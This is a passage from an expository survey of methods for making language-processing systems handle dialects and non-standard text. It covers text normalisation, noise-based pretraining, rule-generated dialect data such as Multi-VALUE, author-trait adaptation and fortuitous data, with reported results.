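Researchers can also rewrite unusual text into standard spelling before a program processes it, instead of collecting dialect. *To Normalize, or Not to Normalize* (van der Goot, Plank and Nissim, 2017) compared this with learning from raw tweets. With neither method, the tagger labelled 82.2 per cent of words in tweets correctly. Automatic rewriting raised this to 84.1 per cent, word representations learned from 760 million raw tweets raised it to 88.5, and both methods together raised it to 88.9. Even perfect rewriting by hand reached only 86.7 per cent. For AAE-like text, Jørgensen and colleagues found that rewriting with a dictionary made their tagger worse.

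Plank repeats Eisenstein's question about whose norm such rewriting should follow. Even "labor" and "labour" have no neutral standard form. Rewriting dialect grammar can also change the meaning. Changing "he be tripping" to "he is tripping", for example, loses the information that he does so repeatedly. That may not matter to a housing office that uses the rewritten message only to choose a department, but it would make an interview transcript inaccurate.

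The opposite approach is to make standard training text less tidy. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2 on ordinary German, Italian and Arabic web text. In one version, they inserted, deleted, changed or swapped letters at random. "Heute" ("today") might become "helte", whereas a South Tyrolean speaker might write "heinte".

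On German dialect requests, the model identified what the speaker wanted 61.1 per cent of the time before the extra training, 65.4 per cent after training on clean text and 71.2 per cent after training on text with random errors. Errors that imitated real differences in pronunciation gave a smaller gain, to 67.4 per cent. Averaged over all methods and nine tasks, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on dialect and 0.8 on the standard languages, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points without any text collected for the dialects.

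Training on text with random errors added cannot teach a model a new word or construction. In Arabic, where the dialects differ from the standard in vocabulary and grammar as well as spelling, it brought little or no improvement over training on clean text. The method takes little effort and is worth trying where spelling is the main difference, but it would not teach a parser how "done" works in AAE.

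### Dialect made by rules

Rules can supply some of that grammar. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest such system for English, with 189 rules covering 50 dialects. A program analyses a standard sentence and looks for a construction that a rule can change. It might turn "He speaks English" into "He speak English". An atlas of English varieties determines how often to apply each rule: always if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 30 per cent of the time if it is rare, and 60 per cent in between. The meaning stays the same, so the labels on an existing dataset should still be correct.

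When native speakers checked the output, each of the 92 rules with enough examples was right more than 81 per cent of the time, and most were right more than 95 per cent. But a sentence can contain several changes, and each one adds a chance of error. If eight rules are each right 95 per cent of the time, all eight are right in only 66 per cent of sentences. For whole questions, accuracy was 82.7 per cent in Chicano English and 66.1 per cent in Indian English, which has more features to insert.

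Ziems and colleagues report that training on text generated by rules makes models more robust to dialect, but the parsing experiment by Blogett and colleagues is a reason for caution about whether it narrows the gap. They used their own rules to add AAE verbs and Twitter conventions to the treebank, and the two groups' scores rose almost equally, by 5.8 and 5.6 points. The parser did not improve on sentences that omit "is" or "are", although the rules had created many examples of them.

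Rules also miss much of what makes a dialect recognisable. *VALUE* warns that synthetic text cannot fully capture how speakers vary their use of dialect features with the situation. Painter and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they used Multi-VALUE text to train Llama to write in three regional varieties. Judges familiar with Indian and Northern British English usually found the result more dialectal than an ordinary model's writing. Further training that rewarded the model for using listed dialect features did not improve on this. Of the three training methods the team compared, judges least often chose the one with the highest feature scores as producing the most dialectal writing.

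### Telling the program about the author

A program could use information about the writer instead of more text. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results and did not improve tagging. Huang and Paul (2019), in *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, used the information only during training. Their program learns to classify a text and to predict its author's age, gender and location, but a penalty discourages the classifier from relying on features that reveal those traits. Once trained, it needs only the text.

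Some researchers report better classification of tweets and reviews. But they guessed age and gender from profile photographs, and their guesses about whether someone was over 30 matched those of human judges only 68 per cent of the time. Because the labels were so poor, the program may have learned partly from differences between photographs.

Location has helped more in speech recognition. *GLoRIA* (2026) compares adapting a recogniser to regional dialects with and without the speaker's location. Using location reduced the word error rate from 33.2 to 28.0 per cent for Brabants and from 55.9 to 43.0 per cent for French Flemish. Pronunciation often changes gradually from place to place, so a system can apply what it learned in one town to the next. Differences in language by age and class do not follow geography in this way, and text messages seldom come with reliable information about the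 writer's age or class.

### Fortuitous data

Many of these methods try to avoid the labour of annotation, which is the basis of Plank's objection to simply labelling more text. Plank's chart of 39 languages and 12 kinds of text has 468 combinations, not counting dialects. Annotating 20,000 words for each, at the Penn Treebank's planning rate of 750 words an hour, would take about 12,500 hours for a single pass, and people would be writing differently by then. The gain from 250 tweets suggests that a small, well-chosen sample can still be worth annotating, but choosing it requires knowing in advance what kind of text the program will process. Plank criticises most domain adaptation methods for the same requirement.

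Plank would replace some of this labelling with fortuitous data, the by-products mentioned earlier:

- Web pages contain links and formatting. If a phrase links to an encyclopedia article about a person, it is probably a name, so a program can learn from it without an annotator.
- Annotators disagree. If they often hesitate between two tags for a word, a program can treat confusing those two as a minor mistake.
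- Readers and writers leave traces such as eye movements and keystrokes. A pause in typing might mark the boundary between two phrases.

The Urban Dictionary tags are an example of the first kind, and they worked. But unlabelled text and its by-products still have to come from someone. Jørgensen and colleagues' AAE-like corpus included subtitles, which reflect how scriptwriters think people talk, and hip-hop lyrics, which are no more typical of everyday speech than other song lyrics. Links come from people who make web pages. Keystrokes would cover more people but would intrude on their privacy. Fortuitous data therefore reduces annotation work but does not remove the problem of selection.

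Unlabelled text also cannot replace a labelled test. When Khan and colleagues removed the old books from their corpus, CroissantLLM became much better at predicting unseen text from its Québec sources, with perplexity falling from 15.9 to 10.5, the best result of any version. A developer who measured only perplexity would have concluded that removing the books was an improvement, although that version had lost nearly all its gains on regional expressions.
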